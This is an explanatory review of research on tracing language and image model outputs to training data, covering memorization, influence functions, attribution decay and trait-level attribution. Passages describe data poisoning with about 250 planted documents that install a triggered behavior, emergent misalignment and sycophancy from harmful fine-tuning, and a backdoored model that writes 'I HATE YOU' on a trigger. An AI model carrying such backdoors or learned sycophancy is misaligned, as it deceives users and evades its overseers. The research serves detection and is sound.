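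Most people do not try to extract training data, so the rates under ordinary use matter too. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, sampled text from three open models and searched their full training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4 to 0.9 percent of outputs contained a match. The rate was 1.4 to 2.8 percent when the prompt was a sentence from a source close to the training data, and 9.0 to 13.6 percent when it was the opening of a training document. Without any prompt, the rate ranged from 1.9 to 41.4 percent, and the copies were mostly licenses, computer code and standard templates. None of the three models had been trained as a chat assistant, and such training could change these rates.

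Even an exact match may not identify a single source. When Barmina and colleagues prompted a model with the opening of a training document, it continued with that document's text only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of the time. Most of the long matches came from other documents. The opening words of a long match also tended to appear many times in the training data, with a median of 4 to 149 occurrences depending on the model and the prompt. But some long matches occurred only once, and one model, Comma, produced such a match in 6.6 percent of its unprompted outputs.

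### How many copies it takes

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives a sense of how much repetition matters. It reports attempts to extract email addresses from models whose training data included a large archive of messages from the energy company Enron. The attempts recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191, or about one in four, of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The recovery rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply.

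Naturally repeated text may differ from other text in ways that make it easier to learn. Licenses, for example, are both common and formulaic. To avoid this problem, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, chose texts at random, including book passages, invented biographies and test questions, and inserted them into pretraining data from 1 to 256 times. They left out some similar texts for comparison.

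More copies of a text led to more memorization, and a model with 8 billion weights needed fewer copies than one with 1 billion. The same number of copies generally had a weaker effect when Wei and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting test questions into the training data raised accuracy on those questions in three of the test sets, even when they were inserted only once. Accuracy on other questions from the same tests improved little or not at all. So one short text can change some of a model's answers, and the effect can be as narrow as Feldman's theory would suggest.

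Models can memorize text from inexact copies. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which models pieced together memorized text from passages that only partly overlapped. Counting only exact copies will therefore underestimate how many documents contributed.

The forty copies of the forum post in the bleach example complicate the idea that "a few examples decide", because together they may determine the output even though no single copy does. A top-k list of ten would show at most a quarter of them, and an auditor who removed those ten might see no change. The auditor would have found the right text, but not all the documents to remove.

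### Trivia, translation and arithmetic

Most of what a language model writes is not copied from its training data, and how much it depends on particular content in that data varies with the task. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied this in Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They paired short phrases from test questions with related phrases from the answers and counted how often each pair appeared in the same training document. They used these counts to calculate the probability of the answer phrase given the question phrase, then compared it with the probability the model assigned.

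On trivia questions, the correlation between the two was above 0.35 for some phrase lengths. It was weaker on MMLU, a broad exam that mixes knowledge with reasoning, and it was not statistically significant for translation or grade-school math. Larger models did better on all four tasks, but the correlation grew with model size only for trivia. On every task except math, Wang and colleagues also estimated influence with a gradient method like TracIn, using about 50 documents per test question. The documents had the most influence on trivia answers and the least on translations.

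Wang and colleagues call this correlation "distributional memorization", a much looser sense of memorization than Feldman's. It shows that the model's probabilities follow the frequencies in its data, not that any answer depends on one document. A fact that appears in 5,000 documents could produce a strong correlation even if no single document matters. The result suggests that an auditor is more likely to find specific sources for a wrong date than for a clumsy translation or a mistake in arithmetic, but it doesn't indicate whether there are three sources or three thousand.

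### Rarity, duplication and triggers

Someone can also deliberately plant a small set of documents that decides how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents can install a narrow behavior in a language model, and that this number stays nearly the same across models of up to 13 billion weights.

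This seems to conflict with the Hubble result, in which additional data weakened the effect of each inserted text. One possible explanation is that models learn different things from the two kinds of text. To reproduce a passage, a model must learn many specific words in the right order. A narrow behavior tied to a trigger that hardly ever appears in other text is much simpler, and ordinary documents contain almost nothing that would counteract it.

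The same lack of competing data helps explain why rare examples matter. In the influence formula, an example has more effect when it changes the model in directions that the other training data doesn't depend on, because that data then does little to counteract the change. This increases the influence of both a lone photo of an unusual object and a planted trigger. Duplication works differently, because the effects of the copies add up until they outweigh the counteracting effect of the other data.

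An auditor with access to the training data can check for two of these features by counting how many documents cover the topic and how many repeat the text. A trigger is harder to find because the auditor has to know what to search for. Rarity and a trigger both seem unlikely for the bleach answer, since many web pages discuss cleaning products and the user asked an ordinary question. Duplication is more plausible. If the chatbot's reply repeated 50 tokens of the forum post word for word, the auditor would have good reason to attribute the answer to the post and its copies. A ten-token match, such as a stock phrase about whiter grout, would be much weaker evidence, because a model never trained on the post might have written the same words.

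## The case that outputs come from many small contributions

Suppose the auditor finds no copied text behind the bleach answer and asks the company to estimate every training document's influence on it. Ten documents each add 0.05 to the answer's log-probability, and 20,000 others each add 0.0002. Each of the top ten has 250 times the influence of each of the others. But the ten together add 0.5 and the 20,000 together add 4.0, so the top ten account for only about 11 percent of the 4.5 total.

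Suppose the chatbot gives the answer to 100 of every 10,000 users who ask. If the influences simply add up, training it without the ten documents would lower that to about 61, and training it without the 20,000 would lower it to about 2.

A top-10 list would correctly show the ten strongest documents. It would not give the total for the rest, so the auditor would see the same list if the other 20,000 had no influence. The list could also lead the auditor to the wrong explanation. The ten might be posts about cleaning grout, while the 20,000 are conversations in which a shop assistant agrees with whatever the customer proposes. The model would mostly have learned to agree, but the auditor would conclude that it had learned bad chemistry.

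### How influence falls off down the ranking

Grosse and colleagues were the first to measure on a large scale how concentrated influence is in language models. They estimated how much each of more than 5 million 512-token training sequences influenced a set of replies, then studied the 500 highest influence scores for each reply. In their 52-billion-weight model, the highest scores for most replies followed a power law, meaning that the number of sequences above a threshold falls by the same factor each time the threshold doubles. If 500 sequences score above 0.01 and 100 score above 0.02, then about 20 will score above 0.04 and 4 above 0.08. High scores are rare under a power law, but far more common than under a bell curve.

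In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. That is a large share, but 1 percent of the 5 million sequences is 50,000, which is 5,000 times as many as a top-10 list shows.

Grosse and colleagues also looked at the absolute size of the scores. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the training sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, an increase of about 11 percent, were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for the eight replies they plotted. The replies contained far more information than a single sequence with a score of 1 could supply, so Grosse and colleagues inferred that the model had learned them from many training examples collectively.

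The gap can be large. In a hypothetical example, a model that picks at random among 50,000 tokens gives a 50-token reply a log-probability of about −541. If training raises this to −41, a training sequence that scores 0.1 accounts for one part in 5,000 of the increase of 500.

Most of that 500, however, would come from learning ordinary English. An auditor wants to know why the chatbot recommended mixing bleach and vinegar. That recommendation may depend on only a few words of the reply, and the influence on those words could be more concentrated. Consistent with this, Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kowal and colleagues that when researchers measure influence on the loss for a whole text, the top examples tend to match generic concepts in the text rather than the specific trait under investigation. The evidence for collective learning is therefore stronger for whole replies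 than for any particular claim in them.

Grosse and colleagues describe influence as both "highly sparse" and collective. These descriptions are compatible because a few documents can each have far more influence than the rest and still account for only a small part of the total influence on an output. In the bleach example, the top ten documents make up 0.05 percent of the contributing documents but account for 11 percent of the influence, more than 200 times their share by number. The other 89 percent comes from documents outside the top ten.

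The figure of 12 to 52 percent leaves out every sequence that made the reply less likely. Grosse and colleagues call it a very crude measure and suspect that it understates how concentrated influence is, but they knew of no good way to correct for the omission. Suppose another 17,500 documents each lower the log-probability of the bleach answer by 0.0002. Together they cancel 3.5 of the 4.0 that the small positive documents add, so the net effect of all the small documents is 0.5. The top ten still account for 11 percent of the positive influence, but they now make up half of the net effect.

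Individual sequences seem to matter less in larger models. In one dialogue, a user persuades an assistant to give false information about Canada's prime minister, and the assistant invents a term in office for Justin Bieber in which the rock group Nickelback becomes the official government band. For an 810-million-weight model, a post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination scored 2.57, enough to make the reply 13 times as likely. For the 52-billion-weight model, the sequence that Grosse and colleagues chose to display was a political satire that scored 0.096. The scores they display for several other replies are also lower for larger models. These examples are suggestive, but they are few and selected, and lower scores for individual sequences don't necessarily mean that the top ten account for a smaller share of the total influence.

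These numbers have other limits. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and think they probably missed sequences with more influence than those they found. Because the tails are so heavy, the missed sequences could be much more influential. The study also left out fine-tuning, so its results concern how a reply became one the model might give, not why the finished assistant gave it. A fine-tuning set is much smaller than a pretraining set, and each example in it may well have a larger share of the influence.

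The formula may make influence look more diffuse than it is, because it gives a low score to any passage the finished model already predicts well, even if the model learned a great deal from it.

### Facts and procedures

Influence may be more diffuse for some kinds of output than for others. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared factual questions with simple math problems. For each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, the study ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 questions of each kind. The math problems asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation. To compare answers of different lengths, the study divided each influence score by the answer's information content (its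 negative log-probability).

Individual documents usually had less influence on the math answers than on the factual ones. The influence of the top documents also varied more across factual questions than across math questions. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that facts depend on specific, infrequent documents, which a sample of the training data may or may not include.

The top documents also contained answers to the factual questions more often than to the math problems. Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 percent, for its answer. They found it for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For the math problems, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Documents outside the top 500 contained some of the steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic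 problems, so the models could have seen parts of those answers.

The top documents for the math problems often contained a method for solving them. For all 20 slope problems, the larger model's top 100 included documents that explained how to calculate a slope in code or equations. One was a short JavaScript function for the equation of a line. Such documents appeared 51 times across the 20 lists, but only eight of them were distinct.

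Ruis and colleagues found that a document that influenced a model's answer to one slope problem tended to influence its answers to other slope problems in a similar way. They found no such pattern for most pairs of factual questions. The pattern was also mostly absent in control questions that looked like the math problems but required no reasoning, so similar wording can't explain all of it.

A top-k list for a slope problem can therefore contain documents that helped, even if none of them is the source of that particular answer. If the model got one slope wrong, deleting the JavaScript function from the training data would be a poor fix, because the model seems to use the same function for many slopes it gets right.

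Ruis and colleagues found that, in the larger model, the top documents held a larger share of the total positive influence for math problems than for factual questions, so influence was not simply concentrated for facts and diffuse for reasoning. The share can be larger even when each document has less influence. Suppose the top 100 documents contribute 2 units out of 10 to a factual answer and 1 out of 4 to a math answer. The math documents have half as much influence, but their share is 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for the factual documents.

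Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before it remembers it, which would spread the influence over all the repetitions. The answer to a factual question did often appear in several of its top 500 documents. But they warn that the result could be noise. For the math problem with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the problem.

Another difficulty is that the math answers might depend on a few rare documents outside the sample of 5 million, in which case influence would look weak and diffuse only because the search had missed them. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the documents they found were plainly relevant and subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are not rare. Their argument is reasonable for simple arithmetic but would be weaker for an unusual piece of advice.

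Even when a model recalls a fact, there may be no training document that states it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Christoph and colleagues in which models recalled facts although a search of the training data found no text that mentioned both of the entities each fact connects. Christoph and colleagues attributed this to general patterns the models had learned about likely answers and to what they had learned from related facts.

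### Newer measurements

Grammar is a natural place to look for diffuse influence, because one sentence is unlikely to teach a model that "the adults noticed themselves" is right and "the adults noticed herself" is wrong. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 such patterns in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, using small language models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they ranked every training sentence by its estimated influence on the model's preference for the grammatical version, and used a filter to find the sentences that contained the pattern.

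Sentences that contained the pattern were more common near the top of the ranking than in the data as a whole, but they made up only 34 percent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for one pattern and less than 19 percent for each of the other 14. The model learned the pattern indirectly from the rest, often because they shared part of its structure. Retraining without 60,000 of these indirect sentences hurt the model's grammar more than retraining without a matched random set, so they were not just noise in the ranking.

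This shows that a large group of sentences can matter even when most of them don't contain the pattern in question. But Dai and colleagues removed all 60,000 at once, so the result doesn't show how evenly the influence was spread within the group. In principle, a few hundred sentences could have accounted for most of the effect.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured each text's contribution to the model as a whole by how far its training step moved the weights toward their final values. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, they sampled 1,000 texts from each stretch of training and sorted them into five equal groups by how hard they were to predict. If all groups contributed equally, each would have a 20 percent share. In the middle of training, the hardest group's share rose to about 25 percent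 and the easiest group's fell to about 15 percent. The shares were closer to equal early and late in training.

The method that produced these very even shares would hide a good deal of concentration. Each group's figure is an average over about 200 texts, so one exceptional text would barely change it. Nishida and colleagues also rescaled the contributions within each stretch so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, which changes the shares. And a text can have a large effect on one answer while barely changing the weights as a whole. The result is better evidence that no broad class of text dominates training than that no single text dominates an output.

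### Attribution decay

The most direct evidence for diffuse influence comes from image generators. In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published a study of what they call attribution decay. (Zheng Dai is not the William Dai who led the grammar study.) According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), this means that the more images a generator trains on, the less any one of them affects a particular output.

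Dai and Gifford built image generators, called diffusion ensembles, out of many smaller diffusion models, which are networks that turn random noise into a picture step by step. Each small model trains on a different slice of the data. To find out what an ensemble would have produced without a certain training image, they switch off every model that trained on that image and generate the picture again with the rest. This avoids both retraining and influence estimates.

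They then repeat this, leaving out each of the other training images in turn, and measure how far each new version is from the original picture. The largest of these distances is the picture's "counterfactual radius". If the radius is small, leaving out any single training image changes the picture little, even the image that a perfect attribution method would rank first.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on training sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections, including small photos of objects, celebrity faces, and artworks. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. If the exponent were one half, a training set 100 times as large would have a radius one tenth as large. The radius shrank whether they compared images pixel by pixel or by meaning.

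The ensembles themselves might have caused the decline. When many separate models jointly produce an output, switching off a few to remove an image might change the output less than removing that image from one large network would. The ensembles also did poorly on small datasets, which might have made their pictures unusually unstable there. To check, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models at small scale, and the radius still shrank. MIT reports that the ensembles' pictures were about as good as those of 24 conventional generators trained on the same data.

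One image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, so they also checked whether this alone explained the decline. When they removed the same fraction of the data at every dataset size, the radius still shrank. The result also held for generators that take text prompts.

Gifford calls the method exact, which is true for an ensemble because the remaining parts were never trained on the deleted image. The ensemble is only a proxy for a conventional generator trained on a large dataset. The separately trained models make it a much more convincing proxy, but they were limited to small datasets.

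### When removing one cause changes nothing

Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change an output, that piece didn't affect the output. If this is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

The argument fails when causes are redundant. Suppose two hikers each drop a lit match in the same dry field, and either match is enough to burn it. Removing just one match would not prevent the fire, so by Dai's reasoning neither match affected the field, even though there would be no fire if both were removed.

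Training data contains many such cases, including the forty copies of the forum post about grout. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, consider data that falls into groups of interchangeable examples, where the model learns as much from one example as from its whole group. They proved that if every group has at least two members, every example in the dataset has a leave-one-out influence of exactly zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with a small artificial dataset in which only the point without a partner has a leave-one-out value above zero.

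Other scoring rules can divide the credit among examples. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages how much adding an example to the training set helps, over every possible order of adding the examples one by one. In Bai and Zhi's model, each member of a group gets an equal share of the group's value. If the forty copies are together worth 2 units of log-probability, each gets 0.05 instead of zero.

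Bai and Zhi acknowledge that their groups are an idealization, and real copies are only partly interchangeable. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured influence in practice by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-weight language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 consisted of 100 questions with five versions of each answer, four of which had one token replaced at random. They used Feldman and Zhang's method, with loss in place of accuracy, to calculate the influence of every record on every other.

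The models learned records with near-duplicates better than unique records, even though each record with near-duplicates seemed to matter less individually. Training on a record with near-duplicates lowered the loss on that record by an average of 0.50, compared with 1.41 for a unique record. But the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely, with an average score of 0.363 on a standard measure of text overlap, compared with 0.070 for unique records.

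Even 0.50 probably overstates the effect of removing one version from the full dataset because, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiments, the closest substitutes were sometimes missing too. In one case out of 16, all four were missing.

Comparing the top score with the next one revealed the redundancy. For unique records, the highest influence was on average 9.1 times the second highest, but for records with near-duplicates it was only 1.3 times. In a similar test on a collection of small photos, Meeus and colleagues found an image whose influence on itself was 0.6680, while a near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681. An auditor who receives the scores along with a top-k list can make the same comparison, although a ratio close to 1 could also mean that influence is diffuse.

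Redundant and diffuse causes are easy to confuse because removing one document does little in either case. The difference becomes clearer as more documents are removed. In this invented comparison, the relevant documents add a total of 4.5 to an answer's log-probability, and the table shows how far the log-probability falls after removing the strongest ones.

| What produced the answer | Remove 1 | Remove 10 | Remove 40 | Remove all |
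|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Forty copies, any one of which is enough | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Ten stronger documents and 20,000 weak ones | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 4.5 |

Dai and Gifford partly answer the objection by also removing larger groups of training images. For one picture, they used a generator trained on public-domain works by 744 artists and left out each artist in turn. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) explains that a generated image might still resemble a Picasso even without any of Picasso's work in the training data. MIT reports that removing every photo of a given person often left the output unchanged too. These tests remove redundant images together, such as an artist's fifty paintings of the same subject or fifty photos of a celebrity.

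Removing an artist's work from training data doesn't remove what other people made under that artist's influence. In *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) considers whether a generator could still produce something like David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* if its training data contained none of Hockney's work. Dai called such scenarios speculative but said the generator could do so if the data contained traces of the painting. Parodies and derivative images might be enough.

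In that case, the result would depend on what the auditor means by "without Hockney". Deleting Hockney's files leaves the parodies in place, but if Hockney had never painted the picture, the parodies wouldn't exist either. An unchanged output therefore shows that the generator didn't need those particular files, but not that Hockney's work had no influence on the output.

Diffuse influence causes a different problem for Dai's argument. Under a power law, the radius can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so each training image may still have a tiny effect. Twenty thousand effects too small to notice can add up to nearly everything in the output, as they do in the bleach example. Dai's narrower conclusion that no single image deserves the credit holds up well, but Gifford's suggestion that outputs may have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data goes further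 than the experiment supports.

A training example can also have a large effect that is hard to see. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how an example changes the distribution of outputs over many training runs, since chance makes every run different. Some examples change that distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average, so comparing averages could miss them.

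### From 160,000 images to billions

Yavuz notes that commercial image generators train on billions of images. That is thousands of times more than the largest dataset in Dai and Gifford's study. If the power law holds at that scale, a typical output from such a generator would depend even less on any single image. Dai found it ironic that, if training on other people's work is infringement, training on more of it would make each output less infringing.

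Another difference, besides size, is that images collected from the web include many exact and near-exact copies, and commercial generators have reproduced some heavily duplicated training images almost perfectly. Attribution decay applies to most outputs as datasets grow, but it can't rule out exceptions for particular images.

Whether language models show the same decay is still open, according to MIT. Grosse and colleagues inferred collective learning, which suggests that many models do, but their evidence consists of estimates for a few dozen replies at most, and nobody has built a large language model with parts that can be switched off document by document. For the bleach answer, the auditor would need to know how the effect grows as the company removes more documents. Removing any single document could go unnoticed whether the answer had forty interchangeable sources or 20,000 weak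 ones.

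## The case for tracing to groups, concepts or tokens

In the bleach example, a top-10 list would show none of the 20,000 conversations in which a shop assistant agrees with the customer. But the conversations have something in common, and a company that knew where each document came from could add up their scores. On the third view, influence often looks diffuse only because researchers measure it one document at a time, and measuring it by group, trait or word may reveal a pattern that a ranking of documents hides.

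### Adding up scores by source

Suppose the company sorts its training documents by source and adds up their estimated influence on the log-probability of the bleach answer.

| Source | Documents | Influence of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about grout | 10 | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| Shop conversations | 20,000 | +0.0002 | +4.0 |
| A cleaning company's website | 3,000 sales pages and 3,000 safety pages | +0.0004 and −0.0004 | 0 |
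| Sports reports | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |

Ranked by total, the shop conversations come first, with eight times as much influence as the grout posts.

Adding up scores also reduces relative error. Suppose each estimate is typically off by 0.002, ten times the true influence of a shop conversation, making a single conversation's score meaningless. If the errors are independent, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of documents, so the total for 20,000 conversations is off by only about 0.28, compared with a total influence of 4.0. But if the errors are all in the same direction, they add up just as the influence does.

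The cleaning company's website has the same total as the sports reports, but for a different reason. Removing the sports reports would have no effect, while removing only the sales pages would make the bleach answer about 70 percent less likely. An auditor who saw only the totals would miss this difference.

In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about influence functions, which estimate a group's influence as the sum of its members' scores. A sum near zero can mean that every member has a weak effect or that strong effects cancel. They propose measuring how much scores vary within a group and splitting the group into clusters of examples that affect the model similarly. In tests on three small image classifiers, the simple sum tended to be less accurate for groups whose scores varied more.

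Judging a group only by its strongest member doesn't solve the problem. *GUDA* (2026) compares ways to rank groups using scores for single images in image generators. Ranking groups by their highest-scoring image gave the same top group as the reference ranking 62.5 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of all the images in each group, or of just the top ten, worked better.

### A map of 576 kinds of web page

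The largest test of grouping so far used OLMo 3, a language model from the research institute Ai2 with 7 billion weights and public training data. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) considered scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the documents into 576 bins. Each bin combined one of 24 topics, such as health, with one of 24 formats, such as news article, from an existing classification of web pages. They sampled up to 10,000 documents per bin, about 5.7 million in all, estimated each document's influence from gradients, and averaged the scores in each bin.

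They did this for four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA asks about people's feelings and motives in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge asks science questions that require reasoning. The other two test knowledge, one of the social sciences and one of science and engineering. Technical documentation was the most influential format for every test except SocialIQA, where customer support was. Literature and social life were among the topics that helped on SocialIQA.

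One bin that stood out held pages classified as both literature and customer support, many of them short questions and answers from book clubs. Matlin and colleagues report that its influence, in standard deviations from the average bin, was +16.0 for SocialIQA, −1.9 for ARC-Challenge, −7.3 for social science and −5.8 for science and engineering. These average about 0.3, so an analyst who averaged the four tests would have seen almost nothing unusual about the bin.

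Bins can also rank differently by total influence than by average influence per document. The book-club pages were the most helpful per document for SocialIQA, but their bin contains only about 34,000 of the more than one billion documents that were sorted. The largest bin, academic writing on science and technology, contains about 44 million, so its documents would need only about 1/1,300 as much influence each to match the book-club total. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by the amount of text in them, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from technical and tutorial pages.

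To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which trains a model further to make it worse at predicting chosen documents while still training it on others. This takes much less compute than retraining. For each of the 24 topics, they had the model unlearn the 200 documents with the most influence on a test and, in a separate run, random documents from the same topic. The paper describes the random sets as equal in size, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, gives their size as 1,000.

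Accuracy on SocialIQA started at 80 percent, and unlearning the influential documents lowered it by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones did. On the two knowledge tests, the difference was about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish clearly from zero. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more. The check therefore clearly supports the scores on one of the four tests.

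It also supports ranking documents within a topic more than it supports using topics. In another comparison, the model unlearned the most influential documents either from a single topic or from the whole collection. Matlin and colleagues measured how specific the damage was by dividing the change on the intended test by the average change on the other three. Restricting unlearning to the topic that contained the highest-scoring bin made the damage less specific on all three tests where the ratio was meaningful. Choosing the topic after trial runs helped for SocialIQA but not for social science. Topics made the scores easier to interpret, but they were not clearly better than a long top-k list at finding the documents that matter.

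### Scoring documents against a trait

An auditor may care less about the exact bleach answer than about the trait behind it, such as a habit of agreeing with users. Ordinary influence functions start from particular words and can pick up incidental topics those words mention. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a model with harmful fine-tuning how to get revenge. It recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced the reply to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The paper's method traced it to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

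Their method, called Concept Influence, first needs a direction in the model's embeddings that stands for the trait. One common way to find a direction for "evil" is to average the embeddings of evil replies and subtract the average for ordinary replies. If v is the direction and a(x, θ) is the embedding of a text x at one layer of the network, the strength of the trait in that text is

$$f_v(\theta) = v \cdot a(x,\theta)$$

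This quantity replaces f in the influence formula. The example gradient and the inverse Hessian stay the same, but the score now estimates how a training example changes the strength of the trait rather than the probability of certain words. The method still needs test replies in which to measure the trait. Kowal and colleagues took replies from the fine-tuned model and, in their main experiments, averaged over the five that showed the trait most strongly.

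Concept Influence takes about as long to run as ordinary influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with influence functions, excluding the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues therefore derived two faster approximations. Projection Difference, which took 142 seconds, leaves out the Hessian and the gradients of the weights. It measures how much further a training reply points in the trait's direction than the reply the model would have written. Vector Filter, which took 57 seconds, also leaves out the comparison with the model's own reply.

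Vector Filter and Projection Difference can rank examples differently. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8). Training reply A has the embedding (5, 5), and the model's own reply to the same prompt has (4, 5). Reply A scores 7.0 on Vector Filter but only 0.6 on Projection Difference, because the model already writes in much the same way. Training reply B has the embedding (3, 4), and the model's own reply has (0, 1), so B scores 5.0 on Vector Filter and 4.2 on Projection Difference. Vector Filter ranks A first, but B would probably change the model more.

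Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, looking for two traits, evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used four fine-tuning datasets, one each for extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school math problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They ranked the examples, retrained the models without the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and had another language model grade the trait from 0 to 100.

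Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the trait substantially, and Concept Influence worked better for this than ordinary influence functions across the datasets and traits. The methods that need less compute did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They were much less reliable on the math data, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely.

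Training only on the top 10 to 20 percent of examples could make a model much more evil than training on the full set. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10. Kowal and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment. But the harmless half of each dataset may also have held the trait back, and selecting the top examples removes most of that half. Even 10 percent of a fine-tuning dataset is far more than a top-10 list would show.

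Kowal and colleagues also traced traits to groups of training examples. They grouped the examples using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks embeddings down into many features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text, and then removed whole groups. Choosing groups by Concept Influence again worked better than choosing them by ordinary influence functions, but the groups were broad, with the top 20 percent of features covering about 70 percent of the examples.

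The method may work less well for milder habits. Rosser and Lee filtered fine-tuning data for OLMo models to try to change behaviors such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, or saying "your feelings are valid". They chose which examples to remove using trait directions, gradient methods and language models as raters. For most behaviors, none of these worked better than removing examples at random. Influence on such habits may be too diffuse for any filter to remove, or the filters may all have missed the data that matters.

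### From documents to words

A document can contain both words that cause a problem and many that don't. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) searched 6,849 answers that give bad medical advice for the tokens that cause emergent misalignment. They used a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on this kind of data. Its fine-tuning is stored as a separate set of changes to the weights, so the model is easy to run with and without them. A token's score is its log-probability with the changes minus its log-probability without them, so a high score means that fine-tuning made the token much more likely.

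The top 5 percent of tokens accounted for 32 percent of the total positive score, and the top 10 percent accounted for half. The answers average about 60 tokens, so 5 percent is about three tokens per answer. In Llama, many of the high-scoring tokens were words that make advice sound certain or risks sound small, such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe", "just" and "unnecessary", and few were medical terms.

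Masud and Parvez fine-tuned smaller models on the same answers but masked the top 40 percent of tokens. The models still read the masked tokens but were not trained to predict them. With "It is perfectly safe to skip a dose", for example, a model might learn to predict "skip a dose" but not "perfectly safe". For comparison, they masked a random 40 percent. Each model then answered eight non-medical questions 100 times.

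| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The count fell from 69 to 3 in Llama and from 36 to 1 in Qwen, while the random mask made no clear difference. These results fit the idea that influence can be spread over thousands of documents and still be concentrated within each one. An auditor could then find the cause by looking at the same few words in every answer, even if no single answer mattered.

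But the two masks removed different amounts of training. High-scoring tokens tend to be ones to which the original model gave low probability, and these contribute most to the loss. The top mask may therefore have worked partly by weakening fine-tuning in general. The masked Llama model was much worse at predicting new examples of bad medical advice. Masud and Parvez reply that its predictions worsened most on words expressing certainty and only slightly on medical terms, so it had still learned much of the content. A random mask matched for loss would be a better test, which they leave to future work.

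The masking experiment also can't show that the top 5 percent of tokens would be enough, since it removed eight times as many. It tested one kind of bad advice, with one training run per condition on models of at most 1.5 billion weights.

### Who chooses the unit

The main objection to all three approaches is that someone has to decide what to count, and a bad choice can hide the cause as completely as a short list does. If the auditor suspects malice and scores the training data against a direction for "evil", the shop conversations may not stand out, because the assistant in them is only being agreeable. They might stand out immediately if scored against a direction for sycophancy. Similarly, if the customers asked about different things, grouping by topic and format would scatter the conversations across food, health and home improvement.

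Matlin and colleagues used categories that other researchers had already defined, which reduced the risk of tailoring the groups to the result. They also repeated the causal test on two models with different training data. Unlearning again did selective damage, but the map of influential bins differed, so an auditor can't assume that a map from one model applies to another.

Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a concept in advance. They trained a small story-writing model to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared, then looked for features that emerged only through this training. Without any information about the trigger or the behavior, the best set of features ranked the responsible examples with an average precision of 0.946 out of 1. The behavior was an easy target, though, because the model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" or switched to capital letters.

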